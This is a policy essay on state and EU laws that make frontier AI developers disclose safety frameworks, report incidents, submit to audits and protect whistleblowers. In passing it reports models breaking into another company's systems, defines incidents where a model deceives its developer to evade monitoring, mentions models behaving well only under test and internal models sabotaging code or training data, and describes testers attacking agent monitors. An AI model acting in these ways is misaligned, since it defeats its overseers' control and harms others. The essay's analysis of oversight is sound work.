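Provisions that companies had not already adopted fared worse in the negotiations. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to build up their profession, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not require audits. Late amendments also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's original law allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation,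 but an amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also dropped audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois then adopted both audits and whistleblower protection.

### What each duty adds

A duty to publish a framework gives outsiders a standard for judging the company and some of the facts they need to do so. It makes someone only slightly more likely to detect a breach, because most of the evidence about whether the company follows its framework stays inside the company.

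All three state laws also require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. This raises S, the penalty, because a broken promise can now lead to a court case as well as criticism. But the fines are small. The invented company described at the start would lose $200 million in sales by holding a model back for testing, so a $1 million fine would not change its decision even if detection were certain. A court ruling that the company broke the law might do more damage than the fine, since customers and investors would find it harder to dismiss than a critic's complaint.

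The European maximum is on another scale. If the same company had a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, 3% would be $1.2 billion. Leaving aside every other consequence, it would then pay to run the tests whenever the chance of a maximum fine exceeded

200 / 1,200 = 1/6

or about 17%. The Commission would probably not impose the maximum for one skipped test, so the real threshold is higher. But a European fine can at least be large enough to matter.

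A duty to follow a framework makes exact promises riskier, so a company's lawyers will prefer vague ones, and several developers have already made their thresholds vaguer. California's SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's wording is slightly tougher because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while in California they describe how they "approach" it. The European Code goes further and requires a framework to be state of the art. Before selling a model, a company must also decide whether the risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. The company sets the criteria for "acceptable" but has to justify them to the AI Office.

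The state laws separately forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. Honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. The ban makes lying riskier and should make the published documents somewhat more reliable. But it doesn't make companies disclose more than the law requires, and cautious lawyers may cut every sentence that someone could later dispute.

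Audits do the most to raise p, because they let an outsider examine the records. In Illinois, the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. It must provide all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it has published, although it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

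The auditor judges only whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and a developer can comply even if its framework is weak. If a developer has promised only "appropriate" testing and tests a model for two days, the auditor can describe the testing but may have no grounds for calling it a breach.

### Which incidents companies have to report

The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. In all three states a "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

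- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

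The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so it would have counted only under the last item, and OpenAI could have disputed whether each part of that item applied. California may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI accident of the year, partly because the late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Near misses are useful because they reveal dangers before anyone is hurt, but companies can now choose whether to tell California about many of them.

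The European Code is broader. Signatories have two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The five-day limit seems to apply when a model breaks into another company's systems.

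Although OpenAI had signed the Code, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Stage* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The duties already applied that July, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting them.

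### Enforcement so far

There is little to report. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by early December 2026. In Europe, the Commission gained the power on August 2 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such a request can start an investigation but doesn't mean the office suspects a breach. The office is also small for the job, with 36 staff in its model evaluation unit when the new powers began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

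The public can't yet tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported to California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until January 1, 2027.

One possible test case is xAI, which revised its framework in June 2026. Zhu's study of framework revisions found no published explanation for the changes, although SB 53 requires a justification for any material change. xAI may have an answer, but the attorney general could look into the omission without access to the company's records.

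It is also hard to find a decision that a developer clearly made because of these laws. The largest changes of 2026, such as OpenAI's pauses in training, followed accidents and objections from staff. The laws may eventually have the most effect on companies that would never have published a framework voluntarily or that want to withdraw one.

### Protecting staff who report a breach

Much of the evidence of a breach is known only to employees. For example, a company might report that it tested a model for six weeks when it had tested an older version. The engineer who ran the tests would know this, but an outsider reading the report could not. The engineer also has the most to lose by speaking, since the company can dismiss or sue them for revealing secrets.

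SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information, or stop them by contract from doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints, update the person who complained every month, and share complaints every quarter with officers and directors, except any officer the complaint accuses.

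The rules of proof matter because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. The employee first has to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the disclosure. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

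But the law protects employees only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Posts on X and magazine articles are not covered, so SB 53 would not have protected what Jacob Coxon and David Robinson told the public when they resigned. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring used a protected route, but they might still have had to show that the danger was specific and catastrophic in scale, which is difficult before anything has gone wrong. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

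Illinois gives the same group of employees similar protection. In Europe, the Code gives a ban on retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies. These channels raise p without requiring a regulator to inspect anyone, which is useful for an office with 36 evaluators. They work only if staff know about them and believe the protection is real.

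### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers have had the same kind of access to a model as customers. They can test how it responds to prompts, but not whether the developer properly monitors its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees, usually in the company's offices. Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and meat inspectors already work on site.

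The evaluator METR tried this first. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. Anthropic wanted the monitoring to work, so the test clearly helped by providing information.

The second assessment was harder. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The two groups could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their findings are more independent than OpenAI's own review, but OpenAI still decided what they could see.

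Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Reviewing several companies can show whether a weakness is common across the industry, which reviewing one company cannot. But this arrangement depends on each company's continued goodwill, and an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has some reason to soften its criticism.

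Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study showed that control over publication is as important as access. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep editorial control and the company to have only a narrow right to remove sensitive details. The evaluator would tell readers whether a removal affects the conclusions, so they would at least know when something important was missing.

They also recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government. Dario Amodei has promised that Anthropic will host evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman has promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. Neither promise is legally binding, so either company could end the arrangement if an evaluator finds something embarrassing. The audits in Illinois are compulsory but limited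 to compliance. A law requiring companies to host evaluators with this much access would combine the strengths of both.

### Models that only the developer uses

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A developer can therefore use its most capable model internally for months without publishing a report on it. It must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are confidential. The European Code asks companies to describe how they use a model to develop other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the law nor the Code sets out in detail what a company has to disclose.

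This gap matters because a model with access to the developer's own systems can do unusual damage. It might insert a flaw into the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions that a company should answer about its internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. These include how long the models usually work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who may use the models and for what.

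Some answers would interest competitors. A sudden shift of computing power to internal research could reveal a company's strategy, and rivals might speed up their own work in response. The paper proposes giving the public broad summaries and sharing sensitive figures only with regulators or outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. A company's reputation could still suffer if a regulator dislikes what it finds, as the paper accepts, but that possibility is a large part of the benefit to the public.

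### An industry standards body

Google has proposed an industry-funded standards body under government supervision. Such a body could probably hire specialists faster than a government can and revise its tests without waiting for a legislature to act.

American stockbrokers have had a similar arrangement for decades. Their industry-funded regulator, FINRA, writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. FINRA's penalties have force because a firm generally can't sell securities to the public without joining. An AI standards body that members could leave after a bad result would add useful expertise, but S would stay low.

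### The case against compulsion

The most common complaint about compulsory transparency is its cost. Companies have to write reports, answer regulators and, in New York and Illinois, help pay to run the system. The $500 million threshold spares small developers most of this, and large developers already write many of the documents for their own purposes. Three weeks with one METR evaluator can't have cost Anthropic much. Costs would rise if every state wrote different rules, which is a fair argument for a federal law if it is at least as strict as the state laws.

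Rules can also become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. To try to address this, California will have a state department recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. More importantly, the laws give companies discretion, and they constrain companies less as that discretion grows. Companies write their own frameworks, and the European Code lets a developer use a different method if it achieves equal or better safety.

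Company secrets can leak from a regulator or auditor. The laws allow redactions, require officials to limit access to the most sensitive reports and exempt those reports from public records requests. Regulators and auditors can reduce the risk further by reading documents on the company's premises. Leaks would still be possible, so a regulator should probably not collect details it has no plan to use.

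*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This partly benefits the public, because a company that expects its faults to come out has a reason to fix them. But managers might also put less in writing, which would make both the audit and the company's own safety work worse. To reduce this fear, the European Code recognizes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Legislators could go further and lower the penalty for faults that a company finds and reports itself.

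The hardest objection to answer is that legal duties can become box-ticking. A company may produce every document on time without becoming any safer, and filling in forms may leave its safety staff less time for research. The problem is worse when models can tell they are being tested, and Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve it. An auditor can then confirm that the company ran its tests, but not that the results are valid.

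The regulation of AI medical devices in the United States suggests what a stronger system looks like. Rost's comparison rates accountability there as strong. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can order a recall. It had authorized more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025. Most were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. Frontier models are much harder to judge, so a regulator's power to block one would help only if its evaluators could tell a safe model from one that only behaves well during the test.
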